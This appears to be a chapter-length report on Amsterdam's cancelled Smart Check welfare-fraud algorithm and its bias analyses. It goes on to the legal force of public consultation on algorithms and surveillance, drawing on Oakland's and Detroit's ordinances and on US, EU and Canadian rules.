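When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may refer it to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people."

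City staff began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer applicants and be right about more of them. Anyone who receives too much in benefits has to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping people out of that debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. One internal document projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

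Officials knew that such systems had gone badly wrong elsewhere in the Netherlands. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of these parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" whose risk factors included education, neighborhood, parenthood and gender. This time the city worked more openly. When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for code and documents in 2023, the city complied at once, though the newsroom had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere.

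The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy." This label covered mistakes as well as fraud, and the city admitted that staff applied it subjectively, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Like foster care placement in Allegheny County, the label recorded what staff had concluded about people. If caseworkers had misjudged one ethnic group more often, the model could learn to treat that group as more likely to cheat.

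The final version used 15 inputs, including earlier welfare claims, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine," which adds up a separate contribution from each input so that staff can see what produced a score. If an applicant's earlier benefits contribute +0.4, her assets −0.3 and her addresses +0.2, and everything else cancels out, the total of 0.3 converts to a score of 1/(1 + e^−0.3), or 0.57. Smart Check flagged scores above 0.56, so it would flag her. Staff could see that her addresses had pushed her over the threshold, but not whether moving often is a fair reason to investigate somebody.

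### What the Participation Council advised

The Participation Council (*Participatieraad*) advised the city on work and welfare and had up to 15 members, both residents and representatives of interest groups. At the end of 2021, the Smart Check team presented the model's purpose, data, variables and bias analysis to the council, explained how it would change staff's work, and answered questions. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes this as an in-depth discussion. Two more meetings followed. The council included people living on benefits, who saw the variables more than a year before the live pilot and could issue formal advice. Allegheny County is not known to have offered parents anything comparable.

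In March 2022, the council advised that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued." It thought that the model was biased because it used variables such as year of birth, and that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. It also thought the city would process far too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, as only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Finally, it objected that the city was running algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

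The 3 percent figure supports the second ground, though less directly than it seems to. At that rate, about 47 applications in the later pilot would have been fraudulent, and the model flagged 408. Even if it had caught all the fraud, nearly nine out of ten flags would have been on people who had committed none. But the model was also meant to flag honest mistakes that could leave someone in debt, so the city would have counted many of those flags as correct. The city was weighing the intrusion against all errors, while the council considered only fraud.

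The city used part of the advice but continued with the project. Its developers reduced the number of variables, removed age and others that might discriminate, and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. Before the pilot, the city published a description of the model in a public register. The council ended its involvement after about six months. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that any version would have won over the whole council, because its members felt too strongly about the benefit system and feared another scandal. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project.

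Removing variables only partly addressed the first ground, and it could do little about the other two, which concerned whether the city should be scoring applicants at all and who had authorized it. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) explains that bias often arises because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. But in May 2022, the same month the city published the handbook, its analysts tested Smart Check and found that it was biased by nationality even though it did not use nationality.

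### Which applicants the first model wrongly flagged

For this test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

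Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality, using the four measures that the Pennsylvania figures illustrated.

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positives as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

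The model was harder on people without Dutch nationality by three of these measures, but harder on Dutch people by the false discovery rate, since their flags were more often wrong. The percentages imply that 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were investigation-worthy, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch, so the city could not have equalized every measure.

The city chose the last measure, reasoning that a needless investigation harms people and that every group should bear an equal share of that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The reasoning is sound, but another official could have objected that the chosen measure does not account for how many people in each group had done nothing wrong. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with a correct application would have had a 34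 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch one. The gap would be much smaller among ordinary applications if few of them deserve investigation. The city's account of the Participation Council's meetings does not mention asking members which measure they preferred.

To correct the bias, the developers reweighted the training data. In a hypothetical example, 40 out of 100 Western applicants and 60 out of 100 non-Western applicants are investigation-worthy. The developers would count each investigation-worthy applicant 1.25 times if Western and 0.83 times if non-Western, and reverse these weights for applicants with nothing wrong. Both groups would then appear to be 50 percent investigation-worthy, making the model less likely to treat characteristics associated with nationality as warning signs.

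This worked on the old data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of false positives, and the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city missed the second change because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, even if it couldn't close them all, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

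Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its AI systems, thought the whole approach was mistaken. He warned officials that a model could treat migrants and non-migrants equally on average and still discriminate against migrant women. Suppose there are 100 people in each of four groups, and the model wrongly flags 8 Western women, 16 Western men, 16 non-Western women and 8 non-Western men. The error rate is 12 percent for women, men, Western applicants and non-Western applicants, so the model passes any test that looks at gender or origin alone. Yet non-Western women are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as Western women. The city could test for this combination too, but de Zwart argued that there would always be another, such as migrant women in certain postal codes, and that the smaller groups would be hard to check.

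### The pilot in 2023

The model flagged 408 of the 1,582 applications in the live pilot. These figures come from Çapkurt's *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (2025), a Dutch law journal article that draws on the city's evaluation reports. Çapkurt is vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission that approved the project. The application form told people about the algorithm and let them opt out. Nobody did, perhaps because they didn't mind, didn't notice, or thought refusing would look suspicious.

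When the model flagged an application, staff worked through a checklist of six questions before any investigation, such as whether the three data points that most influenced the model clearly pointed to something unlawful. They then decided whether to send the application to an enforcement specialist or to the ordinary benefits staff. The benefits staff made the final decision in either case.

Sources give different dates for the pilot. The city's account gives April to August 2023, *Researchworthiness*, the model's public description in the Algorithm Register, gives April to July, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. Accounts of how the pilot worked also differ. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so nobody could compare the two directly. The Pulitzer Center story describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model,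 at least at the start, when the pilot covered a limited set of applicants.

The bigger disagreement is over the results. According to the city, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Çapkurt likewise reports that it selected investigation-worthy applications more effectively than the manual process. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and that the chance of finding an investigation-worthy application hardly changed. If an office goes from 100 investigations to 130 and half are justified both times, the needless ones rise from 50 to 65, so the two accounts can't both be right about the same stage. Perhaps one counts the model's flags and the other counts what remained after staff used the checklist, but neither source explains the difference. The journalists' figures also came from the city, which ran their tests on its own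 records to protect applicants' privacy and returned only totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The threshold may explain why the model flagged so many people. By the cost formula, a threshold of 56 percent implies that a needless investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case, which suits a project meant to reduce investigations. But this holds only if the scores are accurate probabilities. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the city's welfare population. If the true share of investigation-worthy cases were 50 percent in the training data and 7 percent in the population, the odds behind a score of 0.56 would fall from 1.27 to about 0.1, a probability of roughly 9 percent. The threshold would then imply that a missed case is about ten times as bad as a needless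 investigation. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and noted that the city could easily have raised it.

The bias was harder to explain. It had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. The reweighting may have overcorrected, but the change could also have been partly due to chance. If about 200 of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, a 22 percent gap would mean about 110 wrongly flagged women and 90 men. A model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, which fits the city's conclusion that its bias analysis was inconclusive. De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. That would have given them a clearer answer, but it would have meant continuing to flag real applicants with a model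 that might be discriminating.

### How the project ended

In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended that the city stop using Smart Check. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown that it was necessary or useful enough to justify that risk. He also questioned using AI on people as vulnerable as welfare applicants. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to end the project. The official reason was that the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that some parties would rightly have criticized him.

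No method of selecting people, including selection by caseworkers, could meet a requirement to rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt makes a similar criticism and argues that the question is how much bias is acceptable. More statistics would not have answered that question. TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) reports that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far fairness measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination. Before the pilot began, when nobody knew which group would fare worse, the city could have asked the public how large a gap between groups to tolerate.

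The parties GroenLinks and D66 asked for a technical session on the model and its evaluation, which took place in March 2024. On April 17 the city council agreed with the alderman's decision. By then the Participation Council no longer existed, because the city council had voted on January 24 to repeal the ordinance that established it. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) explains that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly, and that the city would consult organizations representing welfare recipients until it had prepared a new arrangement. The repeal decision doesn't mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the Participation Council's opposition to the model contributed to the repeal.

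### Back to the caseworkers

Cancelling the model restored a process that the city also knew was biased. While developing Smart Check, the city had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said ending it was "a bit like no decision," because many of de Zwart's objections also applied to the caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

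The strongest part of the officials' case is how they handled the project. They had found that their own department was needlessly investigating many people, and they built an alternative that they could inspect and adjust. They tested it first without consequences for applicants, and dropped it when the live results were bad. De Koning said the team wanted to see whether the model would work, rather than insist that it must. By the city's rough estimate, the whole effort cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

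But the comparison with caseworkers doesn't show that the city needed a model. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system discriminated and added that the Participation Council had always said so. The city could have audited its caseworkers' decisions and used the results to change their instructions without scoring any applicants. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

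Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the city council from 2024, lists other safeguards. A second person checks every decision on an application, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the department does not ask about or record religion or origin. The second person may catch individual mistakes but may share the first caseworker's assumptions. Not recording origin also makes it harder to detect bias against people of a particular origin. The draft does not mention the bias the city had measured among its caseworkers, though a note in the text suggests possibly adding a reference to the Smart Check analysis.

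The same draft describes a broader change, closer to what the Participation Council wanted. The city planned to treat an application as a request for help, distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes, reduce fines, and give each staff member fewer cases. Advocates had complained about distrust, paperwork, and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. National law limits what the city can do about these problems because it requires municipalities to punish some mistakes.

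Amsterdam still uses other algorithms. In an October 2023 letter to the city's audit office, Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) acknowledged the risk of bias but defended using algorithms for tasks such as checking whether drivers have paid for parking. Asked in 2025 about using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, Bodaar answered, "Niente, zero, nada." But since July 2025 the city has used a tool that identifies requests that qualify for local tax relief, according to Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, and staff make the final decision. The Algorithm Register also describes a system for self-employed people seeking assistance. It initially accepts their answers, compares them with other records, and grants about 5 percent of applications without a caseworker. Because both tools are used to identify people to approve, a person they fail to pick out is not under investigation for fraud, though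 people can still lose money or time through a mistake.

### Whether participation was crucial

The city now presents Smart Check as a success for participation, though not for the model. In its account on Open Research Amsterdam, the city concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role in the development phase." *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), a summary of that account, credits the Participation Council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm" but does not mention that the council wanted the city to stop.

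The claim about development is partly true. Members identified variables that could lead to discrimination, and the developers removed some of them before the pilot. But the council had not asked for a better version. By helping to remove the most obvious objections, it may have made it easier for the city to continue a project the council opposed.

Participation had much less influence on whether the project continued. After the council advised stopping, the project ran for about 20 more months, during which the developers corrected the first model's bias and the city scored 1,582 real applications. The alderman's stated reason for stopping resembled the council's first objection, but it also resembled de Zwart's recommendation, which the alderman had received that same month, and he cited the pilot's results to justify the decision. The council seems to have predicted the problem, but the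 city stopped after finding it independently. The council's advice may have made officials more cautious, though the published accounts don't show that it did.

Elected politicians also heard about the pilot late. They first learned of it in March 2023, the month the city planned to start it and a year after the Participation Council had objected to the lack of democratic control. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote. She thought that mentioning an algorithm and fraud prevention in the same sentence should have been enough to start a debate.

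### Whether a consulted body may say no

De Koning's remark that the Participation Council would never have approved the model raises a difficulty, because a group's comments on a particular version may seem of little use if it will reject every version. A council of 15 also could not speak for all of the roughly 35,000 people on welfare in Amsterdam, some of whom might have preferred a model to the caseworkers who were wrongly investigating them. In March 2022 nobody had compared the model with the caseworkers. A veto then would have protected applicants from a model that turned out badly, but it would also have blocked a model that worked well.

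On the other hand, refusing every version can be a considered position. Two of the council's grounds did not depend on how accurate the model was. Someone who thinks the city should not search everyone's records to find a few irregularities has no reason to change her mind when the developers remove a variable. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports a similar result from a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. A right of appeal increased their trust only slightly, and they still rejected the use of AI. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in developing such systems, but Amsterdam did involve them, and they still rejected the model. An agency that accepts only suggestions for improvement has already decided to deploy before it consults anyone.

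Amsterdam could have respected the council's objection without letting 15 people make the final decision. In the spring of 2022, the alderman could have sent the advice to the elected city council, with a written reply to each of the three grounds, and asked for a vote on whether to continue. The city council might well have approved the May 2022 test, which affected no applicants and produced most of the evidence about the model and the caseworkers. It could then have voted again before the live pilot, when real people would face investigation, and set limits in advance on the number of needless investigations and the gaps between groups. Elected officials would still have made the decision, but they would have had to do so publicly and knowing that the affected people objected.

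The city had also asked the Participation Council about only one solution, a fraud model, instead of asking how to reduce needless investigations or spend the money. IJmker recalled a colleague's suggestion that the city could have hired more people to contact residents in person. De Zwart wondered why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such an algorithm would have raised some of the same privacy questions, but the council would have weighed the use of residents' data against the chance to get them money they were owed.

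## What legal force public input has

Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city to stop its fraud model, but the city carried on for about 20 more months. How far an agency can ignore such advice depends on the law as well as the agency's goodwill. The table shows four kinds of legal status public input can have, using the hypothetical housing office whose tenants disagree over whether a model should predict defects or hospital admissions.

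| Legal position | What the office must do before it uses the model | What a tenant could argue in court |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary consultation | Nothing | Nothing about the consultation |
| Duty to consult | Publish the plan and hear the tenants | The office held no hearing, or published the plan too late |
| Duty to consider and answer | Also explain why it rejected the main objections | The office ignored an important objection |
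| Binding vote | Win the vote | The office started without approval |

Allegheny County appears to have held its meetings voluntarily. A US federal agency must usually invite, consider and answer comments on a binding rule, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. But an agency that buys or builds scoring software seldom treats the target variable as a rule, so it may not have to answer comments on it. Emergency procedures can also delay consultation until after the decision, as with the lung score.

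The best-known binding votes take place under city surveillance ordinances, and elected councilors, not residents, cast them. These ordinances therefore test the arrangement Amsterdam could have used, in which an outside body advises and politicians must then decide in public.

### Oakland's ordinance, step by step

In 2013, Oakland, California, planned to connect more than 700 cameras, license plate readers and gunshot detectors in one system. After protests, the city council confined the system to the port and the airport, and in January 2016 it created a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers, according to The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021). A surveillance ordinance followed in 2018. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the revised procedure.

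City staff must notify the commission's chair before they apply for a grant or invite proposals for a new surveillance technology. The chair puts the plan on the next agenda, so the commission can object before the city has funding or a vendor.

Staff must then write two documents. The impact report covers the technology's purpose, cost, effects on civil liberties and record elsewhere, and why each alternative staff considered is inadequate. The use policy sets out who may use the technology, for what, and how long they may keep the data. The commission has 90 days to recommend that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it misses the deadline, staff can go to the council without a recommendation, so the commission can't block a purchase by doing nothing.

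The council decides at a public meeting. It must consider the commission's recommendation, and it may approve the technology only if it finds that:

- the benefits to the community outweigh the costs
- the proposal will safeguard civil liberties and civil rights
- no alternative with a lower cost or less effect on civil rights would be as effective

These findings put the burden on whoever wants the technology. But the council uses its own judgment in making them, and the ordinance doesn't require it to answer the commission's objections one by one.

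The city also reviews each approval every year. Staff report on how they used the technology, who received the data, what residents complained about, any violations, and whether the technology achieved its purpose. The commission then recommends continuing the use, changing the policy, or stopping. The council weighs the costs and benefits again, and if it reverses its earlier finding, the city must stop using the technology. The commission was still reviewing such reports in April 2026. The draft minutes of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026) record that the police would add a statement about policy violations to a report on monitoring phone communications.

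Anyone may sue to enforce the ordinance. People whose data the city collected or kept in violation of it can claim their actual losses, with a minimum of $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. If a department kept someone's data 30 days too long, the minimum would be $3,000.

Most of the procedure concerns whether to use a technology and within what limits. The impact report must list any scores and algorithms involved, so a target variable could come up, but the council doesn't vote on it separately. The exception is predictive policing, which the 2021 amendments banned and defined as software that forecasts where or when crime is likely, or who is likely to be connected to it. This effectively bans certain target variables, whereas the federal health rule on decision tools concerns inputs. The council's reason was that arrest data can encode racist policing,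 an objection witnesses had also raised to Pennsylvania's sentencing tool.

### The lawsuit over Oakland's missing audits

The commission's early record was strong. At its second meeting, in 2016, a deputy police chief explained publicly for the first time how the department used devices that imitate cell towers to locate phones. The commission drafted a policy requiring warrants, and the council adopted it. While investigating a 2017 immigration raid, the commission uncovered a little-known agreement with federal immigration authorities, which the council later ended.

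License plate readers were harder to oversee. Police had 35 on vehicles and had promised audits in their 2016 policy. Brian Hofer, the commission's chair, began asking for records in 2019. In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years because the police had not produced the audits. A council committee instead told the police to hand over the documents. That August, the police brought reports for 2019 and 2020 to a meeting but admitted that they had never done the audits for 2016 to 2018. The records they provided showed that they had kept scans for two years and that the FBI had more access than their policy allowed. The policy limit for keeping scans was six months.

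Hofer sued the city in September 2021, as an individual and as head of the nonprofit Secure Justice. Secure Justice's *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021) describes the commission as a body of subject-matter experts who advise the council, but their expertise is of limited use if they can't see the records. The city's chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, blamed misunderstandings and inexperience rather than obstruction. The commission would have been in the same position either way, because it had no lawyer or investigator of its own. Seattle's privacy office, by contrast, had three full-time employees working on that city's surveillance ordinance alone. Hofer, who has helped other cities set up similar systems, told The Oaklandside, "I don't think it can work at all without an inspector general."

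In 2025 the council again considered license plate readers, this time under a contract with the camera company Flock Safety. The commission voted 4 to 2 against the proposal in October, and a council committee split 2 to 2 in November, Piedmont Exedra reported. The same month, Secure Justice sued again, asking a court to bar the city from using its plate readers and to enforce public records law, according to Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025). In December the full council approved the contract 7 to 1 after four hours of discussion (KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*). The deal would add 40 cameras to about 300 already in use.

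Eight months later the city still had not signed the contract. A local reporter confirmed this with the police and told the Oakland Review of Books for *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) that nobody seemed to know why, though one guess was pending litigation. The existing cameras kept running, probably under an agreement with the state highway patrol. They made about 638 million plate captures in 2025, according to the required annual report. With 300 cameras, that is roughly 5,800 captures per camera per day.

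The ordinance gave the commission a hearing and the public a lot of information, but elected officials then overruled the commission by a wide margin. The ordinance only required the council to decide openly after hearing the objections, though someone who wanted the commission to have a veto would call the outcome a failure.

### Detroit's facial recognition contract and its 2021 ordinance

Detroit's police did not have to face a vote when they first acquired facial recognition. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) recounts that the department signed a contract with DataWorks Plus in 2017 without public input or council approval. By 2020, a coalition of civil rights groups was fighting the contract's renewal. Organizer Tawana Petty told the council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember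 James Tate replied, in effect, that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract that September.

The campaign did lead to a law, Detroit's Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance of 2021, which requires council approval before the city acquires any new surveillance technology. According to the City of Detroit's *CIOGS Surveillance Technology Process Outline* (2025), the council must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights, and that its use will not have "a disparate impact on any community or group." As written, this last test is stricter than Oakland's. Facial recognition would have difficulty passing it, since researchers have found it less accurate for people of color. But the contract that started the dispute predates the ordinance, and departments don't have to publish the required report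 on a technology they already had, according to BridgeDetroit.

| | Oakland | Detroit |
|---|---|---|
| Technology already in use | Staff must submit a policy for each one, starting with those the commission ranks as most harmful to civil liberties | Exempt from the required report |
| Emergency use | Only for danger of death or serious injury, or events with at least 10,000 people | In "exigent circumstances," with no definition |
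| After the emergency | Staff report to the commission and return the technology within seven days, unless the council approves it or extends the deadline | Police can discuss the matter with the council in closed session |

An emergency exception is reasonable, since police looking for a kidnapped child can't wait 90 days for a recommendation. Oakland's version limits how long the emergency can last. Petty, who had supported Detroit's ordinance early on, objected that its version let the police define an emergency and the council approve it behind closed doors. She warned that repeated extensions could cancel the policy. By then she was "beyond exhausted," she told BridgeDetroit in *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology, but is it enough?* Her warning was a prediction, however, and the known violation involved an ordinary deadline rather than the emergency exception.

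A Detroit ordinance requires city departments to publish a report on a proposed technology at least 14 days before any public meeting on the contract. In 2022 the city's police wanted to keep and expand ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. The report came out on September 28, a day after the council approved a $1.5 million extension, BridgeDetroit reported. A month later the council approved a $7 million expansion. Residents sued, and in October 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals (2025) ruled that the city had violated the ordinance. But the court added that "it is not at all clear there is any remedy for this violation," and left that question to the lower court. The city's top lawyer said the ruling did not void the use of ShotSpotter, and the larger contract was due to expire in June 2026, according to BridgeDetroit.

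A duty to consult is weak if the agency can break it, run the system for three years and keep the contract. The case did have some effect, because after the ruling The Detroit News reported in *Detroit police will request bids to replace ShotSpotter tech* that the police would seek competing offers, which would give residents another chance to comment. Detroit's annual reporting requirement has been no easier to enforce. The ordinance requires the council to post its report online by April 30 each year, but BridgeDetroit's reporters couldn't find one and later learned they would have to file a public records request.

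### How often the ordinances work

Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, checked what happened after these laws passed. Twelve of the 14 laws had existed long enough to leave a record, and seven of those 12 places had some form of active oversight. Only Oakland, Davis and Santa Clara County had approved purchases or policies, required revisions, and completed annual reports. Four smaller places showed no activity, perhaps because their police had bought nothing new. Eight of the 14 laws let residents sue in at least some circumstances. These figures are six years old and measure only activity, so a council that approves every request counts the same as one that refuses half.

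San Francisco's 2019 ordinance gave departments until the end of that year to propose policies for surveillance technologies they already had. By August 2024 the city had adopted 53 policies, but 31 of the older technologies, 22 of them owned by the police, still lacked one, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025). The auditors also found that the city had not assigned anyone to monitor compliance.

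Councils do sometimes refuse. San Diego passed an ordinance with a civilian board in 2022, although police won an exemption for city employees working on behalf of federal agencies, according to Gizmodo's *San Diego Citizens Wrest Control of Surveillance Tech*. On November 16, 2026, with a crowd of opponents in the room, the San Diego council voted 7 to 0 to end its relationship with Flock (PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026)). Oakland's council had approved the same company 7 to 1 less than a year earlier. The two cities have similar laws, so politics probably explains the different outcomes. Even when an ordinance guarantees a vote by elected officials, organized residents still have to persuade them.

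### National rules on consultation

National governments have generally asked agencies to consult about risks. In March 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, told them in memo M-24-10 to consult affected communities about AI that could affect people's rights, and to use the feedback in their decisions. If an agency concluded from the feedback that a system would do more harm than good, it was not supposed to use the system. This came close to a duty to consider, but an agency's own chief AI officer could waive it, and the memo gave affected people no way to sue.

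The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which kept a provision on feedback but refers to "end users and the public" instead of affected communities. The end users of a tool like Allegheny's are call screeners, so an agency could ask them whether the score is easy to read and never speak to a parent. Neither memo requires agencies to ask anyone what a model should predict.

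In the European Union, Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk AI. They must describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. The article does not require them to reconsider the system's purpose. A non-binding introductory passage suggests involving representatives of affected groups. The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems until as late as December 2027.

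Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete and publish a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they put a system into use. The answers place the system on one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement. The department must state why it wants to automate the decision, which at least puts the purpose on record. It must also state whether it consulted people inside and outside government, and doing so can improve its risk mitigation score regardless of what those people say.

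None of these rules gives the public a vote on a target variable, a weight or a threshold. Assessors of Boston's timetable could have listed "earlier start times for young children" as a risk and proposed more after-school care, without considering whether the district should have counted the disruption in its objective function.

Some governments want less local review. Pandey and Saxena note that certain jurisdictions have responded to resistance against AI projects by moving to override it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for federal legislation to displace many state AI laws, but the order said the legislation should leave states free to regulate their own governments' purchase and use of AI. In March 2024, San Francisco voters weakened their city's ordinance by approving Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for up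 to a year before submitting a policy, and keep using it while the policy awaits approval.

### What an algorithm register leaves out

People can't comment usefully on an algorithm they know nothing about, so several Dutch cities publish registers of the ones they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested the register of one unnamed city. It listed 18 systems in use, including Avola, software that applies the legal rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. The researchers worked with eight people: four city employees, two staff members from the municipal ombudsman's office, which handles citizens' complaints about the city, and two people from civil society organizations.

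The researchers drew a map of the system using the register and other public documents. In a three-hour workshop, six of the participants then added what was missing and marked what they didn't understand. City employees added the politicians who commission and approve the software. The civil society staff wanted to know who had taken part in the risk assessments and whether the assessments covered the current version. The ombudsman's staff added little because the map had almost nothing about the citizen's experience. One of them said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power."

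The researchers used the completed map to trace how someone could wrongly lose benefits. Suppose a city database has an applicant's old address. The software, Avola, applies the rules correctly to the wrong facts, and a busy caseworker trusts the result because the software "just" follows the law. The applicant complains, and the department sends the complaint back to the same caseworker. Unless someone adds up the complaints, nobody finds out that the database is causing a pattern of errors. The ombudsman then asks how the city tested the software, but the documents don't include that information.

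This scenario is hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, but the documentation was incomplete. The register recorded only that the city had completed a fundamental rights assessment. In the assessment itself, which the researchers obtained, the city answered a question about error rates by saying that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The assessment is supposed to involve citizens and civil society, but the city had lacked the capacity to do this. If Article 27 produces similar documents across Europe, agencies could comply without learning much from the public.

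None of the eight participants had applied for welfare. De Troya and colleagues deliberately chose professionals because they can understand technical documents and act on what they find, and the researchers recommend designing registers with such professionals in mind. This is sensible for finding errors in how a system applies the law, but less suitable for deciding whether the city should look for fraud or for people who are missing out on benefits.

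### Consultation as cover

Critics argue that weak consultation can be worse than none, because an agency can use it to claim public support for a decision it has already made. Mona Sloane and three colleagues warned of such "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). Fernando Delgado and colleagues later surveyed more than 80 papers on participatory AI. According to Pandey and Saxena's summary, most of the projects were consultative, using community members or stand-ins for them as sources of information without changing who made the decisions.

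Pandey and Saxena try to explain why this persists. Agencies have to account for what they do, so they turn participation into records such as attendance counts and coded feedback. They choose the categories in advance, and a question about data security fits those categories better than a demand not to build the system. The researchers call this the "legibility trap," drawing on James Scott's account of how states simplify societies to administer them. If they are right, keeping better records won't help, because officials will still leave out whatever doesn't fit the categories.

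The analysis covered 22 documents, eight from Allegheny County and seven each from Detroit and Oakland. It recorded whether affected people appeared in each document through quotations, paraphrases, statistics or not at all. It also recorded how the text described their input and the agency's decision, where the input appeared, and what community groups had said elsewhere that the document left out. For example, Allegheny County's FAQ gives the number of meetings but not what people said at them. Oakland's ordinance, by contrast, requires consultation before the council can act.

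The researchers conclude that Oakland partly escaped the trap for four reasons. The law allowed a binding refusal before any particular proposal came up, the oversight body was independent of the police, the burden of proof was on the city, and the review recurred every year. These are plausible recommendations, but they rest on one partial success. Oakland had all four at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Detroit has required a binding vote, a finding in the technology's favor and annual reports since 2021, but the city still missed its own deadline.

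Documents are good evidence of what agencies choose to write down, but they can't show what officials heard in the room, what they discussed afterward or why they changed a design. In the Detroit case, Pandey and Saxena say the council's deliberation did not engage with Petty's statement, but their source for the meeting is a public radio report, so a journalist chose which remarks to include. A recording might show whether any councilor answered her.

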